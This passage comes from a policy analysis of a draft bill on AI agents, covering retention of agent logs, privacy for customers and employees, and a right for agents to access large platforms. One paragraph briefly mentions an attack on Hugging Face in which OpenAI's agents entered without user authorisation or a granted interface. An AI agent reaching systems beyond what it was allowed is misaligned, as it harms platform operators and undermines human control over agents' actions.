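The draft would address the commercial part of this problem by barring providers from using or keeping customers' data for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or other secondary commercial purposes. A customer could not waive these protections by accepting Tarn's terms of service, and the deletion exception would give her further control. But the protections do not rule out access through a court order, and they would do little to help her after a theft.

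Employees may have less control over such records. If an employer tracked users' prompts, as Booth and colleagues suggest, its log would contain what staff asked their agents as well as what the agents did. A worker who asked for help drafting a complaint about a manager would have good reason to worry about who could read that request. The concept paper contains no detailed proposal on this point.

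A shorter record would reduce the risk without making disputes impossible to resolve. For the laptop, Tarn could keep a record of the product, the $600 limit, the approval for Quill and the order, and delete the rest of the conversation. The customer might be unable to prove why she wanted a refurbished model, but she probably wouldn't need to.

### Access to platforms

The bill would also create a right of access to large platforms, which is likely to be more controversial than the duty to keep records. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that this access could give attackers more ways in. The draft also covers personal finance services, so a bank with more than 50 million US customers might have to admit agents that it now blocks.

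Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when he presented the bill. The attack is a good reason to worry about capable agents but a poor test of this proposal. OpenAI's agents would not have been custodial user agents, because no user had authorised them to visit Hugging Face. They also got in without being given an interface.

Platforms could still set security standards for agents and refuse any that did not meet them, though the provider would have a proposed 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. Platforms could also exclude agents that "repeatedly" facilitated fraudulent or malicious activity. A single serious attack might not count as repeated, so the security standards would need to cover it.

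A contrary worry is that platforms would use security as an excuse to exclude competitors. The draft would require them to publish their standards and report each refusal to the FTC. Tech Policy Press describes independent agents as a possible "computational counterweight to platform domination", because they could help users find better deals and avoid manipulative designs. Platforms that earn money from those designs have a financial incentive to declare such agents unsafe.

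The right of access could also improve the records. An agent that a platform blocks may log in with the customer's password instead. If the agent has its own interface and credential, Heron can identify its requests, apply a limit to them and revoke its access without locking the customer out. If NIST's credentials included the user's limits and the FTC required platforms to check them, the right of access could improve the evidence more than the bill's record-keeping duty would.
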